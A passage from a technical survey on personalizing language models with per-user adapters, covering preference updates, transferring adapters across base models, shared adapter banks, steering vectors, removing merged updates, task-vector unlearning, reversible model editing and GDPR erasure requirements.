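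To test how a model handles changed preferences, Xie and colleagues built histories from film ratings for imaginary users who like or dislike each of four genres. A first batch gave two ratings per genre. A second batch confirmed some preferences, reversed others and left out the rest. The model then had to predict whether the user would like a new film, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Preference in the second batch | Base model | OPPU, retrained on both batches | WASP, first batch only | WASP, updated |
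|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.510 | 0.783 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Reversed | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| Not mentioned | 0.510 | 0.647 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

OPPU scores at chance on reversed preferences because its training data contains two ratings in each direction and no signal to favour the later ones. WASP without the update is almost always wrong, since it still follows the old preference. With the update, it is nearly perfect, but its hypernetwork had trained on 96,000 histories of the same artificial kind. The result shows that the mechanism can replace one preference and keep another when both are explicit, though real users rarely state their preferences so clearly.

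The gains on real histories are much smaller. For product reviews in date order, WASP scored 0.336 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.326 for OPPU retrained at every step, 0.329 for WASP without updates and 0.279 for the base model. For scientific abstracts, updating raised the score from 0.401 to 0.405, but on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the real text, the updated version (0.260) did slightly worse than the base model (0.263). The case for continually updating writing style therefore rests more on savings in storage and computation than on quality. WASP stores 8.7 MB per user however long the history grows, and once the history reaches 20,000 tokens, an OPPU update takes over 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. That comparison excludes training the hypernetwork, which used tens of thousands of other people's histories.

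### Moving an adapter to a new base model

An adapter fits only the model it was trained on. If a phone maker replaces Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers falls from 28 to 24, many attention layers change type, and the vocabulary grows from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. The old A and B no longer match the new model's weight matrices. Even when the shapes match, the new weights produce different activations. Chen and colleagues copied film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture, and accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

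Retraining on the user's history solves this, but only if the phone has kept the user's choices. Heirloom is designed for a phone that still has the inputs, such as film descriptions, but has deleted the tags. The old model, with its personal adapter attached, reads each stored description and gives a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone saves these probabilities and unloads the old model, since both models may not fit in memory together. It then trains a new adapter, starting from the phone maker's task adapter for the new model, to minimise

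KL(p_old ‖ p_new),

averaged over the stored inputs. The two models need not share a vocabulary, because the comparison covers only the 15 tags. For headlines, the old model writes one for each stored article and the new adapter trains on that text.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 19 people with 92 to 251 films each, using at most 128 stored descriptions per person. The table shows the percentage accuracy for three upgrades.

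| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with task adapter only | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Heirloom with stored inputs | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom with public film descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Same method, old model without personal adapter | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
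| Retraining with the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

With stored inputs, Heirloom roughly maintains the old accuracy on all three upgrades. The same training with a non-personal teacher recovers little or nothing (fifth row), so the benefit comes from the personal adapter. Stored descriptions work better than public ones partly because the old adapter trained on them and often reproduces the user's original tags. The adapter therefore still holds much of the information in the tags after they are deleted from the phone.

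Heirloom is less successful when the phone keeps only part of a long history, or when the task is to write free text. For product ratings on the 4B upgrade, it scored 72.9 per cent with 128 stored reviews, slightly below the old model's 73.8, and 74.5 with all 450. For headlines, it came close to the old model on one upgrade and slightly passed it on the other, but retraining on the journalists' own headlines did better on both.

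On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving a film-tagging adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20 per cent of the battery. Retraining with the tags took about 10 minutes and used 5 per cent, because it needed two passes over the data instead of eight. Moving the adapter with 512 public descriptions instead of a stored history would take an estimated two hours or so and about 60 per cent of the battery, so the phone would have to be charging.

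Heirloom also carries over the old model's mistakes. On two of the three upgrades, it preserved more of the old model's correct answers than retraining did, but retraining corrected more of the wrong ones. That stability helps a user whose old adapter worked well. If the adapter was already out of date, the phone needs new exchanges that show what the user now prefers.

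## Building a user's update from parts shared by many users

An operator who trains private adapters for two film fans with similar habits repeats much of the training and stores much of the same result twice. If adapters overlap, the operator could train the common part once and keep only a small remainder for each user. The savings in training and storage depend on how much of each adapter is specific to its user.

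### The overlap between adapters

Sui and colleagues measured the overlap on four LaMP tasks, using adapters made with OPPU for 49 to 101 users per task. Each adapter consists of 64 matrix updates of the form D = sBA. They set aside one group of users at a time and found the directions along which the other users' adapters move the output most. They then measured how much of each held-out user's update lay along those directions.

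Their measure is energy, the sum of the squares of all the entries in D. If the columns of Q are the common directions, the share of energy that they capture is

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for that sum of squares. Suppose an update moves the output along only two perpendicular directions, with strengths 4 and 3. Its energy is 16 + 9 = 25. If the common directions include the first and are perpendicular to the second, they capture 16/25, or 64 per cent.

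With 32 common directions, coverage was between 54 and 68 per cent. A random set of 32 directions out of 4,096 captures about 32/4,096, or 0.78 per cent. But random directions are a weak comparison, because adapters with the same base model, task and training settings would probably overlap even if their users had nothing in common. So the researchers also pooled the users' records, assigned them at random to imaginary users with equally long histories, and trained an adapter for each. The table shows the percentage of the real held-out updates that each set of common directions captured.

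| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from imaginary users |
|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | 54.1 | 37.7 |
| News categories | 62.1 | 41.1 |
| Scholarly titles | 67.9 | 53.6 |
| Tweets | 62.0 | 46.2 |

Most of the overlap therefore appears even when no adapter corresponds to a real person. Keeping each real person's records together adds 14 to 21 percentage points, perhaps because real people are consistent, so their adapters have to learn how to favour certain tags or phrasings. The earlier task adapter explains little of the overlap, since only 2 to 4 per cent of the energy in the users' adapters lay along its output directions.

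Coverage depends only on the directions in which updates move the output, not on which inputs cause the movement or whether it goes forwards or backwards. Two users' adapters could both have full coverage even if one makes "comedy" more likely for exactly the films where the other makes it less likely. High coverage therefore doesn't mean that users could swap the covered share of their adapters.

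Energy is also a poor guide to usefulness. In a separate analysis of activations, Sui and colleagues examined corrections that would improve the model's answers to film-tagging requests. Eight shared directions per layer captured only 13 per cent of the corrections' energy, but 35 per cent of the benefit that a user's history could predict. The 32 to 46 per cent of adapter energy outside the common directions could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all. The researchers do not report the accuracy of adapters cut down to the common directions, which would test this directly.

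One experiment tested whether the same directions help a user on every request. It calculated how strengthening each of eight common directions in each matrix would affect the model's loss. The rankings of the eight agreed more between two requests from the same user (a rank correlation of 0.145 for film tags and 0.400 for news categories) than between requests from different users (0.008 and 0.059). Even so, differences between a single user's requests accounted for 83 per cent of the variation on film tags and 61 per cent on news categories. This is a reason to choose a new mix of shared parts for each request.

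### Reusing other people's adapters

The most direct way to share is to reuse existing adapters. Per-Pcs (Personalized Pieces) is a 2024 design by Zhaoxuan Tan, Zheyuan Liu and Meng Jiang. The operator trains private adapters for selected users and cuts them into pieces. For a new user, the system picks suitable pieces based on that user's history and assembles them into an adapter without further training.

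Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, combine whole adapters and then add some training. MTA stands for Merge-then-Adapt, and it has three stages:

1. The operator sorts users into groups with similar histories and trains an adapter for the user with the longest history in each group. These are the anchor users.
2. For a new user u, the system finds the anchors with the most similar histories, normally two, and averages their adapters. Anchor i gets the weight αᵢ = sim(u, i) / Σⱼ sim(u, j), so similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
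3. The operator merges this average into the base weights, freezes the result, and trains a rank-4 adapter on the new user's own records.

The output of an adapted matrix is then

h = (W + W_anchors)x + B_uA_u x,

where only B_u and A_u come from training on the new user's data.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, using 100 users with short histories for each task. On film tagging, the averaged anchors alone were 36.1 per cent accurate, the user's own rank-4 adapter alone 29.2 per cent, and the two together 44.4 per cent. On news headlines, adding the user's adapter to the anchors raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.237 to 0.240. The adapter alone also had to learn the task from one person's few records, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the anchors' benefit came from information about the task and how much from information about similar people.

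The method depends on finding a similar anchor, so Li and colleagues expect it to work less well for people whose style is unlike anyone's in the bank. They also point out that the bank goes out of date as users' interests change.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork removes the need to store other people's adapters. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, in which the operator trains a hypernetwork on many users to turn an encoded user profile into a complete set of adapter weights. A new user then needs no training. WASP works on the same principle but also carries a state from one update to the next.

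The hypernetwork can be large, which is a problem on a phone. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a version that uses the language model already on the device to read the user's data, so it needs few extra parameters. The phone generates the adapter once or occasionally, reuses it for every later request, and can delete the extra parameters after generating it. The user's data never has to leave the phone.

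### Changing activations

Two other designs leave the weights alone and change the activations. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) first compared a model's activations with and without relevant personal information in the prompt, and averaged the difference for each user. These averages shared a clear common direction and varied around it from person to person. For scholarly titles, four directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variance, but it took 40 to reach 90 per cent.

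PerFit therefore learns a shared shift from all users and then a personal one on top of it. Both have the form

φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Uh + b − Rh),

where h is the activation and R contains a few perpendicular directions of length one. Rh gives the activation's present position along those directions, while Uh + b gives the position that training has found to work better. Rᵀ turns the difference back into a full-sized vector. The result is to move the activation to the new position along the chosen directions and leave it unchanged along all others. For user u, the model applies φ_shared first and φ_u second, and training on the user's history changes only φ_u.

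In Liu and colleagues' tests, PerFit's personal part was one sixty-fourth the size of an OPPU adapter. PerFit was 63.0 per cent accurate on film tagging, compared with 60.0 per cent for OPPU, but did slightly worse on tweets, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.525 against 0.539.

FleetPilot, introduced in *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), needs no training. It builds a small library of steering vectors for each user, with an entry for each past exchange. For each entry, the model reads the same request and response twice, once after related records from that user and once after records from other people. Because the response is identical both times, the difference in activations over its tokens comes from the context. The system stores this difference at two points in a layer, after the attention step and at the MLP's output.

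When a new request arrives, a search program finds the most similar entries and averages their vectors into s_attn and s_mlp. The model then computes

u' = u + αs_attn and m' = g(u') + βs_mlp,

where u is the activation after attention, g is the MLP, and α and β set the strengths. The first shift changes what the MLP receives, and the second changes what it puts out. Relevant records also stay in the prompt, so the vectors supplement retrieval.

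In tests with 200 users per dataset, FleetPilot had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.182 for headlines and 0.399 for scientific abstracts, compared with 0.178 and 0.385 for OPPU. With about six past records per user, its lead over OPPU on abstracts was similar (0.392 compared with 0.376), but a simpler steering method scored 0.391. The extra step made responses 6 to 16 per cent slower. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a vector may capture the topic or length of the context as well as the user's preferences, a weakness shared by other steering vectors.

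### Eight numbers over a shared bank

LINEUP, the design by Sui and colleagues, combines shared weight updates with a small personal shift in activations. The shared updates form a bank of 32 factors, each a rank-4 update to the query and value matrices of every layer. The operator trains all the factors together on many users' data, so no factor belongs to a particular person.

The first step is to choose factors. LINEUP averages the model's token embeddings (the vectors with which it represents tokens before the first layer) over the user's history, and compresses the result into a list of 256 numbers, e_u. It does the same for the current request to get e_x. Two learned matrices turn these lists into a score for each factor:

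s_u = W_H e_u, and z = s_u + λW_Q e_x.

The history scores s_u select a set of candidates. The combined scores z then select four factors from that set, with λ controlling how much the request counts. Film tagging has only four candidates, so the request affects only their weights. The writing tasks have 16, so the request also determines which four the model uses.

The weights come from the softmax function, wₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the update to matrix i is

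D_i = Σₖ wₖF_{k,i},

where F_{k,i} is factor k's change to that matrix. Suppose that the history gives four factors scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the request adds 1, 0, −0.5 and 0. The combined scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A different request from the same user might put most of the weight on the second factor. Four factors of rank 4 give an update of rank 16 at most, twice the rank of an OPPU adapter.

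The second step is the personal correction. At one to three of the middle layers, the model computes

h' = h + V_ℓc_u.

The matrix V_ℓ has eight columns, each a shared direction for that layer, and the eight numbers in the user code c_u set how far to move along each one. The product V_ℓc_u is a steering vector, and every corrected layer uses the same code. Within the prompt, LINEUP applies the vector only near the end or at both ends, depending on the task. It also applies the vector to each generated token.

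A third shared matrix G supplies a first guess for the code, c₀ = Ge_u. Ten training steps on examples from the user's history then minimise

J(c) = L(c) + λ_res‖c − c₀‖²,

where L is the usual loss on the user's own outputs. The second term keeps the code close to the first guess, which limits how far a few unusual records can pull it. Everything except the code stays fixed.

To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the results on two tasks.

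| Version | Film tagging, accuracy | Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 0.470 | 0.477 |
| Shared factors, random candidates | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| Shared factors, ignoring the request | 0.585 | 0.523 |
| Shared factors, no user code | 0.634 | 0.549 |
| With the first guess at the code | 0.639 | 0.555 |
| Full LINEUP | 0.645 | 0.564 |

On film tagging, the shared factors account for 16.4 of the 17.5 percentage points that LINEUP gains over the task adapter. The user code adds the other 1.1 points, about half of which come from training on the user's records. The benefit depends heavily on using the history to pick the right factors, so most of the personal information is in the history encoding e_u. These results therefore don't show that the eight numbers in the user code can describe a person's taste in films.

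### Accuracy and storage

Sui and colleagues also compared LINEUP with the other designs except FleetPilot. Film tagging and news headlines are the most informative tasks, because all the methods ran on both, and they have 3,302 and 6,725 test questions, respectively.

| Method | Film tagging, accuracy | News headlines, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 0.470 | 0.186 |
| One retrieved record | 0.552 | 0.198 |
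| OPPU | 0.619 | 0.216 |
| Per-Pcs | 0.503 | 0.187 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.521 | 0.213 |
| MTA | 0.526 | 0.218 |
| PerFit | 0.632 | 0.207 |
| LINEUP | 0.645 | 0.222 |

LINEUP has the best average on all six tasks in the comparison, including film tagging and headlines. The designs that reuse or generate adapters do much worse than OPPU on film tagging, where Per-Pcs recovers less than a quarter of OPPU's gain. On headlines, every method except Per-Pcs comes close to OPPU or beats it.

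The researchers were evaluating their own design in this comparison, and they used one base model from 2023. They tuned LINEUP for each task on separate validation users and used published code for the other methods. LINEUP's lead over OPPU alone doesn't show that it beats a private adapter used with retrieved records, since OPPU with four retrieved records had reached the same 0.645 on film tagging in the earlier experiments.

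The ranking may also depend on how long the users' histories are. MTA trails OPPU by nine points on film tagging here, where the test users are the most active. Li and colleagues found MTA ahead by 44.4 to 41.7 per cent among users with short histories. However, all the film-tagging accuracies in their main comparison are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 questions and that MTA answered only two more correctly.

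The news-category task is a better test of short histories. On this task, Sui and colleagues limited each user to a few early records. With one record, LINEUP was 80.6 per cent accurate, OPPU 79.3 and PerFit 67.9, while the task adapter alone scored 78.3. PerFit was still below the task adapter with 32 records, but scored 81.8 per cent with the full history, which averages 220 records. An operator using PerFit would need to leave it off for new users.

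Shared designs should have their clearest advantage in storage. The next table gives calculated sizes at 16-bit precision, excluding the base model. The first four rows use the settings for news categories, and the last two use the settings for product ratings.

| Method | Shared by all users | Per user | Total for 1,024 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 12.6 MB | 8.4 MB | 8.60 GB |
| PerFit | 2.4 MB | 1.6 MB | 1.61 GB |
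| Profile-to-PEFT | 615 MB | none | 615 MB |
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 151 MB |
| Per-Pcs | 908 MB | 16.8 MB | 18.1 GB |
| MTA | 2.0 GB | 20.0 MB | 22.5 GB |

LINEUP's bank contains 67 million parameters, the same number as 16 OPPU adapters. With the other shared parts included, it takes less space than OPPU with 17 or more users and less than PerFit with 95 or more. In the test, which had 49 users, PerFit was smaller.

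PerFit's storage requirement depends heavily on the task. Its personal part has about 790,000 numbers per user for news categories, but only about 66,000 with the film-tagging settings of Liu and colleagues. At that smaller size, PerFit would need roughly 135 MB for 1,024 users, slightly less than LINEUP.

Per-Pcs and MTA take up more space than private adapters in this count, which defeats much of their purpose. Part of the reason is that the Per-Pcs figure includes a finished adapter for each user, although the operator could store a list of pieces instead and reassemble the adapter when needed. MTA's personal adapter has a low rank, but its size of 10 million parameters corresponds to rank 4 on all seven large matrices in each layer. The OPPU adapter has rank 8 but covers only two of them. Li and colleagues report that MTA needs much less storage than OPPU, so the comparison evidently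 depends on which matrices each method adapts.

FleetPilot has no trained bank. Each steering vector takes up about 10 kB, and each user has fewer than 100, so a user's total stays under 1 MB, compared with 18 MB for a LoRA adapter in the same experiments. A user's vectors take up more space than LINEUP's code, but they need no shared training.

The 16-byte figure for LINEUP also excludes the history encoding e_u, which the model needs at every request. The operator can either store the encoding, which adds 512 bytes per user at the same precision, or keep the user's history and recompute it. For 100 million users, the codes and stored encodings would take about 53 GB, far less than the 840 TB that OPPU adapters would need. LINEUP also trains a separate bank for each task, so a service with six tasks would need about 900 MB of shared storage.

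### What remains after a user leaves

An operator can delete a LINEUP user code at once, but that alone removes very little, because most of the personalization comes from the history encoding, which the model can still use to select factors. The operator also has to delete the encoding and the stored history. If the user joined after the bank was trained, nothing of the user then remains in LINEUP, because fitting a new user leaves the shared parts unchanged.

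The bank itself, like a shared task adapter, keeps the influence of the people whose records trained it. A growing service would probably retrain its bank on newer users from time to time, and the bank would then keep their influence too. Sui and colleagues did not test deletion or check whether the bank memorizes text. It may have the capacity to do so. Other researchers measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter in small adapters, and at that rate the bank's 67 million parameters could hold about 17 MB. Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork and PerFit's shared shift raise the same difficulty.

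In Per-Pcs and MTA, the operator at least knows whose adapter each shared part came from. If an anchor user leaves, the operator can delete that person's adapter, choose another anchor, and rebuild the update of every user who depended on the deleted adapter. With MTA, this includes retraining those users' personal adapters, which were trained to correct the old merged model. The merge into the base weights can be reversed if the operator keeps either the original weights or the averaged adapter, although Li and colleagues call it irreversible.

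FleetPilot leaves the base model untouched, so deleting a user's library removes that user's own vectors. Traces of their data may remain in other people's libraries, because each vector there is a difference from a context made of other users' records. Deleting a single record may also leave traces, since the record may have served as context for the user's other entries. The operator would then have to recompute those entries' vectors without it.

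## Removing an update that was stored separately

An operator who has kept a user's adapter separate from the base model can remove it by detaching it, which requires no training or data. The model then computes Wx again instead of (W + sBA)x. It behaves exactly as it did before the adapter was attached, provided that W has not changed and nothing produced with the adapter is still in use.

### When detaching is enough

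Ordinary LoRA training does not change W, but some variants change it before training starts. Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used library for training adapters, offers several of these. According to Hugging Face's LoRA guide, the variant LoRA-GA starts with a non-zero adapter and subtracts a matching term from the base weights. Detaching the trained adapter then leaves the modified weights, and the operator has to reload the original file to recover W.

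Training can also change parameters outside A and B. Many layers add constants, called biases, to the product Wx, and PEFT can train these along with the adapter. According to the documentation of MindNLP, another library with the same LoRA options, a model with trained biases will not match the base model even after the operator disables the adapter. Detaching the adapter also does not change a task adapter or shared bank that was trained on the user's records.

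Merged copies are easy to overlook, because a service may have merged the adapter on some of its machines to save time. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page describes a status check that lists the attached and merged adapters for each matrix. If the check reports "irregular", an adapter is merged into some matrices and missing from others, and the model's answers are probably wrong. The page recommends reloading the whole model and its adapters.

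An adapter's effects can also remain in caches after it is removed. While a model writes, it stores some of its attention results for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. A service can reuse these results when a later request begins with the same text. If they were computed with the adapter attached, they will still affect the base model's output after the adapter is gone. Hugging Face's guide calls such a cache "tainted" and uses a separate one, computed without the adapter, for the base model. The operator also has to clear any finished answers the service saved for reuse and delete backups of the adapter, since a stored update can reveal something about its training data.

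### Subtracting a merged adapter

Hu and colleagues suggested that a service could switch tasks by subtracting one adapter's product from the merged weights and adding another's. The subtraction would recover W exactly if computers did not round each number to the nearest value their format can store. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The gaps between storable values grow with the values. Just above 0.00098 the gaps are 0.0000076 wide, and around 0.01 they are 0.000061 wide, eight times as large.

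Suppose that a weight is small and its update is about ten times larger:

- stored weight: 0.00099945
- update: 0.0100098
- exact sum: 0.0110092
- sum as stored in bfloat16: 0.0109863
- after subtracting the update: 0.00097656

The recovered weight is about 2 per cent too low. All of the error comes from the merge, when the sum is rounded to fit the wider spacing between representable values. With the same update, a weight of 0.00002 would be recovered as zero.

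Subtraction should restore most weights exactly. If the merged value falls in a range with the same spacing as the original weight, subtraction nearly always returns the original, because the rounding error is smaller than half a gap and the second rounding removes it. The errors are therefore concentrated in weights that the update moves into a coarser range. After a single merge, the effect on the model's answers is probably too small to notice, but the weights no longer all match the originals, so the operator cannot prove exact restoration by comparing them. Errors can also build up on a server that merges and subtracts one user's adapter after another in the same copy of the model. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits makes the errors far smaller but takes twice the memory.

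Quantization also makes it harder to remove a merged adapter exactly. It stores weights in very few bits, often four, which allows only 16 levels. A common scheme divides the weights into small blocks and scales the levels to the largest weight in each block. If a merge changes that weight, the levels move for the whole block, and the software rounds every weight in it again. Subtracting the adapter and quantizing again may not restore the old levels. Hugging Face tells users to expect small deviations whenever they merge into a quantized model.

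Keeping a saved copy of the base model avoids all of these problems. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, and one copy serves every user. Reloading it also reverses changed biases, partial merges and the altered starting weights of LoRA-GA, which subtracting sBA would not fix. An operator can still get the speed of a merged model by merging the update into a second copy and deleting that copy afterwards.

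### Removing one update among several

Suppose an operator has merged three updates, so the weights are W + D₁ + D₂ + D₃. If each update was trained on W alone, subtracting D₂ leaves W + D₁ + D₃. Apart from rounding, these are the weights the operator would have had without D₂, regardless of the order in which the updates were merged and removed.

Subtracting an earlier update can leave a model that fits later users poorly if their training started from a model that already contained that update. Take a model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves in training to the value that best fits the data. That value is 3 for the first user's data, so the first update, D₁, is 3. For the second user's data it is 5. Training from the base model would make the second update, D₂, equal to 5, but training from the model that contains D₁ makes it 2. If the first user leaves and the operator subtracts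 D₁, the weight becomes 2, which is a poor fit for the second user's data.

Removing D₁ from the stacked version also fails to remove the first user's data. D₂ came out as 2 because D₁ was 3, so D₂ still depends on that user's records after D₁ is gone. The operator has to retrain D₂ without D₁, as with MTA's personal adapters. An operator who expects deletion requests should therefore train every user's adapter from the same fixed starting point and record that starting point.

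### Subtracting a task vector

Some of what a person wants removed may never have been a separate update, as with letters that were already in the base model's training data. One approach is to create an update for the purpose of subtracting it. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it:

τ = θ_tuned − θ, and θ' = θ − λτ.

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and λ sets how much to subtract. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a version in which the operator fine-tunes the model on the unwanted data until it overfits, then subtracts the whole resulting change in weights.

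Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

Later work has found that the task vector method's losses in general ability add up when removal requests arrive one after another, as they would at a company that receives deletion requests every week. An operator can also unlearn data by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the data less probable. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a proof that the task vector method converges, which makes it less likely than gradient ascent to remove too much.

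Subtracting an update can also harm skills that were meant to be kept. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports tests on models that control robots. Subtraction and four other removal methods all reliably suppressed the unwanted skill, with no successes in 20 attempts at it. But subtraction could remove one skill and spare the other in only two of five pairs, whatever strength was used. That proportion may not carry over to language models.

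The direction of the subtraction seems to matter. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tried to remove a hidden trigger planted in the training data of image models, using a task vector from a substitute task. Further training on clean images alone moved the weights almost at right angles to this vector, so it did not lead the model towards the change that removed the trigger.

When a person asks for their data to be removed, subtracting a task vector is a poor substitute for detaching an adapter. Detaching an adapter removes a separately added term, but pretraining never added τ as a separate term. Subtracting τ therefore does not give the model that training without the person's letters would have produced. The operator also has to train on the letters again to compute τ, and the shared weights then contain −λτ, a change derived from the data the person wanted removed.

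### The Separable Expert Architecture

A service can avoid these problems by never training shared weights on users' data. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, April 2026) describes such a design from Microsoft AI, with three layers. The first is a frozen base model. The second is a set of four shared LoRA adapters, called experts, for security, programming, data queries and general instructions. They are trained on data that excludes the service's users. The third is a folder for each user, called the proxy, which holds everything personal and takes up 2 to 5 MB.

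The proxy holds three things: a list of preferences among the experts, a set of steering vectors, and a rank-4 personal adapter. For each request, a small classifier first gives every expert a weight w₀ᵢ. The user's preferences bᵢ then adjust the weights:

wᵢ = max(w₀ᵢ + λbᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(w₀ⱼ + λbⱼ, 0).

The model adds the experts' updates in these proportions, adds the personal adapter, and applies the steering vectors at three of its middle layers. The researchers trained the personal adapter on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while keeping all shared weights fixed.

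To delete an update, the system first runs the model without the proxy and compares its output with stored output from the unpersonalized model. It then overwrites and deletes the folder and logs the event. Because the system combines the experts and the personal adapter into one merged adapter for each request, the operator also has to make sure that no merged adapter remains in memory.

Schneider and colleagues tested the design on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with four invented users. Their check uses KL divergence to compare how often each token appears in the two sets of text. Because the model samples words at random, two runs of the same model also diverge, by about 0.15. The deletion passes if the divergence is at most twice that, or about 0.30. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons that would pass at other thresholds.

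| Threshold, as a multiple of the noise level | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.9 | 16.7 |
| 1.5 | 51.3 | 60.0 |
| 2.0 (the one used) | 81.9 | 89.2 |
| 2.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 |
| 3.0 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

The pass rate climbs steadily on both sides of 0.30, which is simply where the threshold lies. The researchers, however, describe the failures as a separate group, with a sharp boundary at that point and no ambiguous cases. A rate of 82 or 89 per cent mostly reflects how variable the generated text is and how strict a threshold the operator picks.

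Without the proxy, the model runs on exactly the same weights as the unpersonalized version, so any remaining difference should come from random sampling and doesn't count against the design. Schneider and colleagues call the check a sanity test and base their guarantee on the files being stored separately. Comparing next-token probabilities on fixed prompts would remove the sampling noise, and repeating the check with the proxy deliberately left in place would show whether it can detect a failed deletion.

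There is less evidence that the personalization works well. The main measure of style is the number of a user's keywords that appear in an answer, which averaged 1.71 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. An answer to a security question will contain security terms even without personalization, so this count is a poor measure of whether the user would notice a difference. The test for leakage between users was also easy, because each of the four users worked in a different field. Two security specialists with different tastes would be harder to tell apart with this test, though their files would be just as separate.

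The researchers acknowledge that a deletable design limits how deeply a model can adapt to a person. They did not compare it with OPPU or the other methods tested on LaMP, so the amount of adaptation lost is unknown. The experts do at least give the model general skills without drawing on other users' data, which Salemi and Zamani's private adapters did not do.

The proxy also creates a security risk, because it gathers what the system has learned about a person into one small folder. A thief who copied the folder could probably load it into a public copy of the same base model, so it needs encryption and access controls. If the operator switches to a new base model, the personal adapter is useless until the operator regenerates it or transfers it to the new model. And if the company later improves the shared experts with data from users' conversations, as the researchers propose to do with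 noise added for privacy, the simple guarantee no longer covers those experts.

### Edits stored as switchable modules

The same principle works for single facts. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attached a list of corrections, called a codebook, to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's input activation for a question the model answered wrongly, and the value is an activation that leads to the right answer. If a new question's activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, that key's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

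GRACE never changes the model's weights, so removing the whole codebook restores the original model. Removing a single correction is harder because corrections can share an entry. When a new correction lies close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of adding an entry. In one test, 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model needed only 137 keys, so deleting one key would undo about seven corrections on average.

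Deleting an entry may also leave side effects if it was close to an older entry with a different answer. When the newer entry is added, GRACE shrinks the older key's radius, setting both radii to half the distance between the keys. Deleting the newer entry does not restore the older radius, so some paraphrases that the older entry used to cover may get the wrong answer again. To undo the edit fully, the operator needs a record of earlier radii or has to rebuild the codebook without the unwanted correction.

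Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* by never altering an entry after making it. Their system, SoLA, trains a separate rank-4 LoRA module for each edit, freezes it, and stores a key for the input that should activate it. The model uses a module only when a question's activation lies within a small fixed distance of the module's key. The operator undoes an edit by deleting its key.

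The demonstration covers five questions. The unedited model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, the edit changed this to Cancer, and deleting the edit's key brought back Hydra. Three other deletions also restored the original wrong answers, while a fifth edit, whose key was kept, still worked. Five examples are very few, but the argument again depends mainly on the design, which keeps the base weights frozen throughout.

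Luo and colleagues overstate the novelty of this method when they call it the first reversible editing in the literature. Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that users of GRACE could easily undo edits, and Caddeo and colleagues class both GRACE and SoLA as reversible by design. SoLA adds the ability to remove one edit without disturbing the others. For private data, the operator has to delete the trained module as well as the key, because the module still contains what it learned.

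### What the law on erasure requires

Even after a service fully deletes an adapter, it may still hold data that the person is entitled to have erased. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, including when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis exists, when the organisation no longer needs the data, and when the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions, for instance for legal claims and some research. The right covers all the personal data that the organisation holds, so a service that deletes an adapter usually has to deal with the stored history, the training examples and the logs too.

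The GDPR has no special rule for model weights, so much depends on whether they count as personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from the model, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. It said regulators have to judge this case by case. California took a similar position in 2024, when it amended its privacy law to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

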